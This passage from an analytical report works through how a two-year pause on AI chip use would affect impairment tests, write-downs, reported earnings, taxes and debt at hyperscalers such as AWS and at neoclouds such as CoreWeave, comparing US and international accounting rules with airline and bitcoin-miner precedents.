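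The table applies the test to the one-year-old example chip, as if it were the only asset its owner had to consider. Fair value is the sum of the future rents, discounted at 10%. Figures are rounded.

| Two-year pause | Future cash | Book value | Result | Fair value | Write-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36,600 | $33,333 | Passes | $29,200 | $0 |
| Idle-only pause | $15,600 | $33,333 | Fails | $10,900 | $22,400 |
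| Production halt | $22,500 | $33,333 | Fails | $16,000 | $17,300 |
| Full freeze | $36,600 | $33,333 | Passes | $24,200 | $0 |

In the idle-only pause, the write-down of $22,400 is larger than the $18,300 that the pause costs the owner. The other $4,100 had already been lost before the pause, because the chip was worth only $29,200 but straight-line depreciation had left it on the books at $33,333.

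The full freeze costs the owner $5,100 but causes no write-down, because the first stage of the test counts a dollar of rent in year seven the same as a dollar next month. Extending the freeze from two years to five would affect the result only by adding the cost of looking after the chip for longer.

### How close is the freeze to failing?

The chip passes the test by about $3,300, so it would fail if its owner had to spend more than that on it over the two idle years. Upkeep would probably cost less, at around $900 for the chip and its share of the building, based on the Epoch AI figures used earlier.

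The owner leaves loan interest out of the calculation, so a neocloud's debts can't cause its chips to fail the first stage. EY would also leave out indirect costs such as management. In its example of a trucking company, the driver's pay counts against the truck's income, but the salaries of schedulers and managers probably don't.

A difference of a few dollars can decide whether a chip passes the test, and so whether its owner records a loss of thousands. With upkeep of $3,200 over the two years, the chip passes and the owner records no loss. With upkeep of $3,400, it fails, and the owner writes it down by about $12,000 to its fair value, which now reflects both the delay and the upkeep. A company whose chips only just pass may have to warn investors that a small change in its estimates could lead to a large loss.

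The result also depends on lengthening the chip's life. An owner can count only the cash that arrives within the remaining useful life, plus whatever it expects to get for the chip at the end. An owner that keeps the original schedule can count only three years of rent, worth $27,750, so the chip passes only if the owner also expects to sell it for at least $5,600. This is plausible because the chip would have two more years of rent ahead, worth about $7,700 to a buyer at a 10% discount rate. But lengthening the life first would be simpler, and US rules allow it, because a company that revises a useful life during the test uses the new life to estimate the cash.

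### When nobody knows what kind of pause it is

The table assumes that owners know on the first day whether newer chips will keep arriving, but in practice they might have to guess. US rules let a company use either its single best estimate or a probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, though it must consider how likely the alternatives are.

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the pause will be a full freeze and a 40% chance that chip makers will carry on. The chip passes if the owner uses the best estimate, which is a freeze with $36,600 of future cash, but fails if the owner uses the weighted average of $28,200. For the chip to pass on the weighted average, the owner would need to be about 84% sure of a freeze.

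EY gives a more extreme example, in which an asset with a book value of $100 million passes the impairment test under one method and is written down by $85 million under the other. Two neoclouds with the same chips and expectations could therefore report very different results. However, a company's impairment forecasts have to be consistent with those it uses elsewhere, such as in its budgets, and EY notes that US regulators have challenged companies whose impairment forecasts didn't match what they had told analysts.

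### Older chips fail even in a freeze

The one-year-old chip passes the test partly because it is young. The next table repeats it for older chips, using the same rents and leaving out upkeep.

| Age when pause begins | Book value | Future cash, full freeze | Write-down, full freeze | Write-down, idle-only pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $33,333 | $36,600 | $0 | $22,400 |
| Two years | $26,667 | $24,600 | $10,000 | $20,300 |
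| Three years | $20,000 | $15,600 | $9,100 | $17,100 |

In this example, any chip more than about 19 months old fails the impairment test. It fails because straight-line depreciation has fallen behind the chip's real loss of value. The owner expects the same total rent with or without the freeze, but the freeze forces the owner to run the test. About $6,500 of the $10,000 write-down on the two-year-old chip is value lost before the freeze began. For the three-year-old chip, it is $6,800 of the $9,100.

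The dispute over how long chips last affects whether a pause would lead to write-downs. If rents fall by 15% a year instead of 25%, and the chip is worth the same when new, one-, two- and three-year-old chips all pass the impairment test in a full freeze. If rents fall by 40% a year, even the one-year-old chip fails. Large write-downs during a freeze would therefore be evidence that chips lose value quickly, as critics claim, although journalists would probably blame the freeze.

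In an idle-only pause, the one-year-old chip fails at all three rates.

### What is a fair value during a pause?

Owners would find it hard to measure fair value because there would be few sales to compare. Fair value assumes an orderly sale, so the price a bankrupt neocloud got by selling thousands of chips in a hurry would not be a good guide. Companies would probably estimate fair value from future rents, as the tables do, and the estimate would depend heavily on the return buyers wanted. If buyers wanted 20% a year instead of 10%, the example chip's fair value in an idle-only pause would be $7,900 instead of $10,900, and the write-down would be $25,500.

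A chip's fair value depends on what other buyers could do with it as well as on what its owner may do. If a government banned only one developer from using its chips, a buyer would still pay close to the normal price for them. That developer's loss could be small if it expected to sell or rent out the chips. If a pause covered everyone, there would be no such buyer.

### Why grouping could spare a hyperscaler

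Companies seldom test a single chip for impairment. They find the smallest group of assets that brings in cash largely independently of other assets, and compare the whole group's future cash with its book value.

EY illustrates this with a bus company that runs five routes under a contract with a city. One route loses money, but the contract doesn't let the company drop it, so the company tests all five routes together. If the company could drop the route but chose to keep it, it would have to test that route separately. Four hotels that share only a reservation system would probably not count as one group.

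Suppose a hyperscaler and a neocloud each have 1,000 of the example chips when an idle-only pause begins. Each company's chips have a book value of $33.3 million and will bring in $15.6 million. The neocloud's chips form their own group, so it writes them down by $22.4 million.

The hyperscaler uses its chips together with ordinary servers, networks and buildings, which have a book value of $50 million and can keep running. If these other assets bring in $100 million over the period of the test, the whole group, including the chips, has $115.6 million of future cash against a book value of $83.3 million. The group passes the test, so the hyperscaler writes down nothing, even though its chips have lost as much value as the neocloud's.

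How large an asset group a hyperscaler could justify depends on its business. Meta uses its chips itself, so their income is hard to separate from its other assets' income, and a very large group is natural. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out particular models of chip at published prices, so those chips' income is easier to identify. An auditor could argue that they belong in their own group, especially since a company has to reconsider its groups whenever it tests for impairment. Switching off all the AI chips in a data center is a large change in how the company uses them, which would support that argument.

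The choice of group also determines how many years of cash flow count, because the period is the remaining life of the group's most important asset. If that asset is a building with 20 years left, the hyperscaler can count 20 years of cash flow, but it must subtract the cost of replacing the chips during that time.

A hyperscaler that passes the test still has to check whether its estimates of the idle chips' useful lives and scrap values are right, and it may have to depreciate the chips faster. The loss would then appear in its accounts over several years instead of in one quarter.

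A neocloud's best protection against a write-down is a contract that obliges the customer to keep paying. If the customer owes $12,000 in each of the two idle years, the chip's future cash flows rise from $15,600 to $39,600 and it passes the impairment test. The neocloud would have to show that the contract still holds during a government-ordered pause and that the customer can afford to pay.

A company that could hand its chips over to a lender would still have to record the full write-down. According to EY, the Board refused to limit write-downs on assets financed by loans for which the lender can claim only the asset itself. If the lender later takes the chips and cancels the debt, the company can record a gain then.

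### After the write-down

The fair value becomes the chip's new book value, which the owner then depreciates. In the idle-only pause, the owner spreads $10,900 over the remaining five years, so the yearly charge falls from $6,667 to about $2,200. The rents after the restart don't change, so the chip will then look unusually profitable.

US rules don't allow the owner to reverse the write-down, even if the reason for it disappears. Suppose everyone expects a two-year pause, but governments lift it after one year. The example chip can then earn rent for four more years and is worth about $20,200. A US company still carries it on its books at $8,700, the written-down value less one year's depreciation.

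### The international test

The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* requires companies to look for signs that an asset may be impaired, and it lists the asset becoming idle as one of them. The company then compares the asset's book value with its recoverable amount, which is the higher of what the company could sell the asset for, after selling costs, and the discounted value of the cash it expects from using it.

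Unlike American rules, international rules have no first stage that ignores delay, so the two give different results in a full freeze. The one-year-old chip's future rents are worth $24,200 after discounting, so an owner under international rules writes the chip down by $9,100, while an owner under American rules writes down nothing. About $4,100 of the write-down is value lost before the freeze, and the other $5,000 or so is the cost of the delay. In an idle-only pause, both owners write the chip down by $22,400.

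Under international rules, a company must reverse a write-down if its estimates improve. When governments lift the pause a year early, the company raises the chip's book value from $8,700 to $20,200 and records a gain of about $11,400. The new book value cannot exceed what it would have been without the write-down, which here is $26,667.

Under IAS 36, the owner can't reverse a write-down merely because time has passed. As the end of a freeze approaches, the chip's future rents get closer and their discounted value rises, but this doesn't justify a reversal because the chip can do no more work than before. A freeze that lasted exactly as long as everyone expected would therefore produce no reversals.

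Grouping works much the same way under both systems. IAS 36 gives the example of a damaged machine on a production line. The machine alone is worth less than its book value, but it earns nothing by itself and the line is profitable, so the company records no loss. The company may still have to depreciate the machine over a shorter period. A large cloud company outside the United States could make the same argument about its idle chips.

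The international test better reflects what a freeze would cost because it includes the cost of delay. But the largest chip owners are American, and their accounts could show no loss from a freeze that cost chip owners $80–150 billion. An idle-only pause could lead to large reported losses, mainly at American companies that do little except rent out chips.

### Airlines in 2020

When the pandemic stopped most air travel in 2020, airlines parked thousands of aircraft. They accounted for the planes they meant to fly again very differently from the ones they decided to retire.

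Delta retired several aircraft types early, including its Boeing 777s and MD-90s, and recorded more than $4 billion of fleet-related charges that year. American recorded about $1.5 billion for types such as the Boeing 757 and 767. Both airlines also parked hundreds of other aircraft that they expected to fly again. They kept depreciating those and mostly did not write them down, because an aircraft with 15 years of flying left can sit idle for a year or two and still bring in more than its book value.

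Airlines usually test all their aircraft of one type together for impairment. If chip owners grouped their chips by generation in the same way, the older generations would fail the test first.

A parked aircraft is more like a chip in a full freeze than a chip in an idle-only pause. New airliner models arrive perhaps once a decade, so a jet parked for a year returns to much the same competition. The airlines' experience therefore suggests that owners could get through a full freeze with few write-downs on their newer chips, but it is little evidence about an idle-only pause, in which better chips keep arriving.

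Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer match in one respect, because governments ordered it out of service. US regulators grounded it in March 2019 after two crashes and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The aircraft were nearly new, and airlines kept depreciating them during the 20 months on the ground. Southwest, which had 34, received compensation from Boeing and subtracted most of it from the recorded cost of its MAX aircraft, which lowered its depreciation in later years.

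A government might compensate chip owners for a pause. Under IAS 16, an owner would record compensation for impaired chips in its profit, separately from the write-down. If the government was slow to decide, the compensation and the write-down could fall in different years.

### Bitcoin miners in 2022

Bitcoin miners are more like neoclouds. They own large numbers of specialized chips that lose value quickly, and many have no other business whose income could support the group in an impairment test.

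The price of bitcoin fell by almost two thirds in 2022, and the price of mining machines fell with it. Marathon Digital, one of the largest American miners, wrote down its machines and its deposits on new ones by about $333 million. Riot, another large miner, wrote down its machines by about $55 million. Both companies faced the same bitcoin price, so the difference suggests that a write-down depends heavily on when a company bought its machines and what it paid.

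Most of the miners' machines were still running, but their owners wrote them down because each machine's future income had shrunk. An idle-only pause would also shrink the future income from chips. Marathon's deposits are relevant to chip owners because the hyperscalers and neoclouds have committed large sums to equipment that hasn't arrived. A company that has paid in advance for chips it won't be able to switch on may have to write down the payment before the chips arrive.

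Bitcoin then more than doubled in price in 2023. The American miners couldn't reverse their write-downs, so machines that were earning well again stayed on their books at the low values of late 2022. If governments ended a pause early, or if demand for AI jumped at the restart, the accounts of American chip owners would understate the value of their chips in the same way.

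## What would idle years do to reported earnings?

With Amazon's AI chips off for a year, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would lose about half its operating profit if AI brings in a fifth of AWS's sales, and almost all of it if AI brings in two fifths. If CoreWeave's chips were off too, the company, which does little besides rent out AI chips, would report an operating loss nearly as large as its yearly revenue. Any write-downs would reduce both companies' earnings further.

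### Which numbers change

Operating profit is what a company earns before interest and tax. A pause reduces it as follows:

fall in operating profit = lost revenue − running costs saved + write-downs

The formula leaves out depreciation on existing chips because the owner charges it with or without a pause, but it does affect the level of reported profit. The owner would report zero profit on an idle chip that was fully depreciated, and a loss of $6,667 a year on one that still had that much depreciation to charge each year. A write-down lowers the yearly charge, so part of the amount written down comes back as higher profit in each later year.

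### A hyperscaler and a neocloud

AWS had sales of $37.6 billion, operating profit of $14.2 billion and depreciation of $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hudson Labs. CoreWeave had revenue of $2.6 billion, an operating loss of $49 million and depreciation of $1.4 billion in the second quarter (CoreWeave, 2026). The table annualizes these figures by multiplying them by four, which assumes no growth. It also relies on three other assumptions.

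- **AI share.** Amazon doesn't disclose how much of AWS's business depends on AI chips. The table uses 20% and 40%, for both sales and depreciation. For CoreWeave it uses 100%.
- **Running costs saved.** These are 10% of lost revenue, about the same as for a B200 at September's rent. CoreWeave's variable lease costs, which include utilities and security at its rented data centers, were about 6% of revenue in the first quarter.
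- **Write-downs.** Every AI chip is like the one-year-old example chip in an idle-only pause. Its write-down is about 2.3 times its yearly depreciation if the pause lasts one year and 3.4 times if it lasts two.

| Billions of dollars | AWS, 20% AI | AWS, 40% AI | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, year without a pause | 56.6 | 56.6 | −0.2 |
| Lost revenue | −30.1 | −60.1 | −10.3 |
| Running costs saved | +3.0 | +6.0 | +1.0 |
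| Operating profit, idle year, no write-down | 29.6 | 2.5 | −9.5 |
| One-year pause with write-down | 19.1 | −18.4 | −19.5 |
| Two-year pause with write-down, first year | 13.9 | −28.8 | −24.5 |
| Two-year pause with write-down, second year | 33.5 | 10.4 | −5.7 |

Without a write-down, the second year of a two-year pause would affect earnings the same way as the first. AWS would probably avoid a write-down, since a hyperscaler may be able to test its AI chips for impairment together with profitable equipment, and a full freeze might not require one. CoreWeave would probably have to take a write-down in an idle-only pause.

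The figures in the AWS columns depend most on the AI share. If that share is about 42%, an idle year would wipe out AWS's operating profit. The write-downs could also be larger than the table shows, because AI chips probably make up a larger share of AWS's depreciation than of its sales.

Amazon could limit the fall in profit by cutting other costs. AWS spends about 43% of its sales on things other than depreciation, including staff. If it cut all of that spending in proportion to the lost sales, its profit would fall by $17–34 billion instead of $27–54 billion. It probably couldn't cut that much in a pause of only a year, and it would need many of the same people when the pause ended.

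The latest figures are larger but lead to much the same conclusion. Amazon (2026) reported third-quarter AWS sales of $46.0 billion and operating profit of $17.8 billion. At that rate, AWS would make an operating profit of $71 billion a year, and an idle year would reduce it by $33–66 billion. Amazon's other businesses made another $10.3 billion in the quarter, so the company would probably stay profitable even in the worst case in the table.

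CoreWeave has no such cushion. Its equity, the book value of its assets minus what it owes, was $5.0 billion at the end of June. An idle year without a write-down would cost it about $12 billion after interest and use up that equity in five months. The write-down alone would be $13 billion for a one-year pause and $19 billion for a two-year pause, not counting chips bought but not yet installed.

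CoreWeave's customers might keep paying, which would reduce its losses. If they paid half their usual amount, its operating loss in an idle year would be $4.3 billion instead of $9.5 billion. But CoreWeave can record its $132.5 billion backlog of contracted and expected sales as revenue only as it delivers the service and keeps it available, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It wouldn't be delivering the service if it had to switch off its chips. Much would depend on a few contracts, since two customers provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter, based on figures from Cape Fear Advisors.

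### Costs that growth has hidden

Under straight-line depreciation, a growing fleet of chips looks more profitable than a stable one because a larger share of its chips are in their profitable early years. This is true even if every chip earns the same total over its lifetime.

In Zeoli's model, with the H100 rents described earlier, straight-line depreciation takes up 29% of a fleet's net cash when the fleet grows by 75% a year, and 40% when it doesn't grow. The table repeats the calculation for the example chip, whose rents start lower and keep falling. The last row shows a fleet that grew by 75% a year before a two-year idle-only pause, during which its owner didn't buy or write down any chips.

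| Depreciation as a share of cash after running costs | Zeoli's H100 | Example chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet growing by 75% a year | 29% | 54% |
| Fleet not growing | 40% | 76% |
| First year after the pause | 56% | 116% |

At the example chip's rents, the fleet would lose money in its first year back. It would still have about 84% of its depreciation charges, but all its chips would be in the second half of their lives.

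The pause would be only one cause of those losses. If the company had stopped growing for any other reason, depreciation would still have risen from 54% to 76% of its net cash. A pause would expose the same costs suddenly, and companies would have an incentive to blame all of them on the government.

Depreciation at AWS has already risen from 11% of sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 15% a year later and 19% in the first quarter of 2026. AWS's profit margin stayed at about 38% because its other costs fell from 51% of sales to 43%. Fast sales growth probably helped by spreading the cost of staff and software over more customers.

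Much more depreciation is coming. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital equipment in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If half of that goes on servers with a six-year life, they will add about $18 billion a year to depreciation once they are in use. AWS's total depreciation was running at $29 billion a year in the first quarter.

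Amazon is counting on growth to cover these charges. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS sales to rise by about 40% in each of the next two years, which would nearly double them. CoreWeave expects its revenue to be running at $20–21 billion a year by the end of 2026, twice the figure in the scenario above. Compared with these forecasts, a pause would therefore cost the companies far more profit than the scenarios show.

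### Would shorter schedules make the hit smaller?

A pause takes away the same amount of profit whether the company depreciates its chips over three years or six, unless there is a write-down. The schedule does affect the profit the company would have reported without the pause. The table compares the two schedules for the one-year-old example chip in a two-year idle-only pause.

| | Six-year schedule | Three-year schedule |
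|---|---|---|
| Book value when pause begins | $33,300 | $26,700 |
| Next year's profit without a pause | $5,300 | −$1,300 |
| Next year's profit if idle, no write-down | −$6,700 | −$13,300 |
| Fall in profit | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Write-down, if required | $22,400 | $15,800 |
| Book value at restart, no write-down | $20,000 | $0 |

On either schedule, the owner loses $12,000 of rent in the first year. The owner reports a larger loss on the idle chip under the three-year schedule, but under that schedule would have reported a small loss even if the chip had been rented out.

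If AWS used a three-year schedule for its AI chips, its yearly depreciation would rise by about $6–12 billion, as long as few of the chips were more than three years old. Without a pause, its operating profit would be $45–51 billion instead of $56.6 billion. An idle year would still reduce that profit by $27–54 billion, so its result would be between a $24 billion profit and a $9 billion loss.

A shorter schedule reduces write-downs because the owner has already depreciated more of the chip's cost. The difference is largest for older chips. On a six-year schedule, a three-year-old chip has a write-down of $17,100 in an idle-only pause, but on a three-year schedule it has no book value left to write down. In a full freeze, no example chip on a three-year schedule would fail the US impairment test at any age. Companies that adopted shorter lives now would report lower profits each year until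 a pause, but smaller write-downs when it came.

### Profits after the restart

The next table shows the one-year-old example chip on a six-year schedule, with and without a write-down. In the full freeze, the owner keeps the original schedule instead of lengthening it.

| Year after pause begins | Idle-only, no write-down | Idle-only, write-down | Full freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (off) | −$6,700 | −$24,600 | −$6,700 |
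| 2 (off) | −$6,700 | −$2,200 | −$6,700 |
| 3 | $100 | $4,600 | $5,300 |
| 4 | −$1,600 | $2,900 | $2,300 |
| 5 | −$2,900 | $1,600 | $100 |
| 6 | – | – | $5,100 |
| 7 | – | – | $3,800 |
| Total | −$17,700 | −$17,700 | $3,300 |

In the idle-only pause, the chip loses $17,700 over its remaining life whether or not the owner writes it down. The write-down moves the loss to the first year.

This could distort comparisons between companies at the restart. Suppose a neocloud has written down its chips and a hyperscaler with identical chips has not. In the first year back, the neocloud earns $4,600 per chip on a book value of about $6,500, a return of 70%. The hyperscaler earns $100 per chip on a book value of $20,000. Investors who looked only at that year's results might think the neocloud was much better at running data centers, even though both companies' chips had earned the same rent.

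After a full freeze, the chip has three years of depreciation left but five years of rent. In its last two years it has no book value, so all its net rent counts as profit. An owner who lengthened the schedule at the start of the freeze would spread the cost more evenly, and would report higher profits during the freeze and for three years after it, but lower profits in the last two years.

Something similar is already happening. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that even its older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, Fortune reports. The company set the depreciation charges on those chips when it bought them, so all the extra rent adds to operating profit. After a freeze, a whole industry could report unusually high margins for the same reason, while its customers paid high prices for old chips.

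Anyone comparing companies after a pause would do better to look at cash from operations, or to add the write-downs back to book value.

### Profit and cash can move in opposite directions

Depreciation and write-downs don't use cash, so a pause reduces an owner's cash by the lost revenue minus the savings on running costs. A pause may also let the owner stop buying chips, which saves a lot of cash but raises that year's operating profit by much less.

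A hyperscaler could save more cash by buying less equipment than it would lose from an idle year. In the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, so it must have spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, after subtracting sales and incentives. In the AWS scenario, an idle year costs $27–54 billion in cash before tax. Amazon could offset that by cutting those purchases by 13–26%.

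Amazon would have good reason to cut its capital spending further, because it couldn't switch on new chips. It might then report a collapse in cloud profits and a large improvement in free cash flow in the same year. How quickly it could cut would depend on its contracts with suppliers and builders. It would also have to decide whether to keep buying for the restart, which would make sense in an idle-only pause with a known end date.

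### The tax deduction is already gone

Many American owners will already have deducted the full cost of a new chip from their taxable income. In 2025, Congress restored the option to deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in the year a company puts it into use, if it was acquired after 19 January 2025. At the federal rate of 21%, deducting the cost of a $40,000 chip reduces its owner's tax bill by $8,400 in the first year.

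This is one reason the tax companies report differs so much from the tax they pay. Amazon's reported tax expense doubled from $9.3 billion in 2024 to $19.1 billion in 2025, but its cash tax payments fell from $12.3 billion to $8.3 billion.

An owner that has already deducted the chip's full cost gets no further tax saving from it during a pause, even though it keeps depreciating the chip in its accounts and may write it down. A $22,400 write-down would lower the reported tax expense by about $4,700, because the company had already recorded that amount as future tax, but it wouldn't change the tax bill for the year.

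The lost rent does reduce the tax bill. With no deductions left, the owner would have paid 21% federal tax on all of the chip's net rent, so losing $12,000 of it saves $2,520. After tax, a two-year idle-only pause costs the example chip's owner about $14,500 instead of $18,300.

That only helps an owner with other taxable profits. CoreWeave lost $564 million before tax in the second quarter and still recorded a tax expense of $62 million. It already has more US tax benefits than it expects to use, and a pause would add to them. It might be able to deduct the losses from later profits, but that wouldn't help it pay its bills while the chips were off.

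### Why a neocloud could run out of money

CoreWeave's biggest problem in a pause would be its debts. The table adds up some of the payments due in 2027. The principal and lease figures come from CoreWeave (2026), the company's filing for March. The interest figure is four times the $1.05–1.15 billion that the company forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2026.

| Due in 2027 | Billions of dollars |
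|---|---|
| Loan principal | 5.7 |
| Interest | 4.2–4.6 |
| Operating leases, mostly data centers | 1.5 |
| Total | 11.3–11.7 |

At the end of June, CoreWeave had $5.5 billion in cash it could spend freely, enough for about six months of these payments. The payments probably total more than estimated here, because the company's debt rose from about $25 billion in March to $35 billion in June. As of March, it had also signed $40.7 billion of leases that hadn't started yet, many for data centers it wouldn't need during a pause.

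CoreWeave expected to receive about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. The money would help, but it is payment for computing that CoreWeave still has to provide. By June it had taken $9.7 billion in advance. If it couldn't provide the computing, customers might ask for refunds, and their contracts would determine whether they got them.

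CoreWeave would find it difficult to borrow enough to get through a pause. In November, even with strong demand for its chips, it ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Unsecured lenders would have even less reason to lend while the company had no income.

CoreWeave's secured loans depend on the same income that a pause would stop. Cape Fear Advisors says the amount CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale can borrow depends on their contracted revenue and on how comfortably that revenue covers their debt payments. The loans also restrict sales of the chips, so CoreWeave couldn't easily raise cash by selling them during a pause, even if it found a buyer.

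The loans come with some protection, but it was not designed for a pause. One of CoreWeave's newest loans, an $8.5 billion facility from March 2026, requires a cash reserve that covers about three months of interest, principal and operating expenses. A pause of one to two years would far outlast it. The lenders can claim the assets of the subsidiary that borrowed the money, but with limited exceptions they can't pursue the rest of CoreWeave.

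CoreWeave would lose the same rent while its chips were off in a full freeze as in an idle-only pause. In a freeze, it could default within months even though its accounts might show no write-down. But its lenders would have a much stronger reason to postpone payments in a freeze, because the chips could still earn enough after the restart to repay most of the debt. The example chip is worth $24,200 at the start of a two-year freeze, compared with $10,900 at the start of an idle-only pause.
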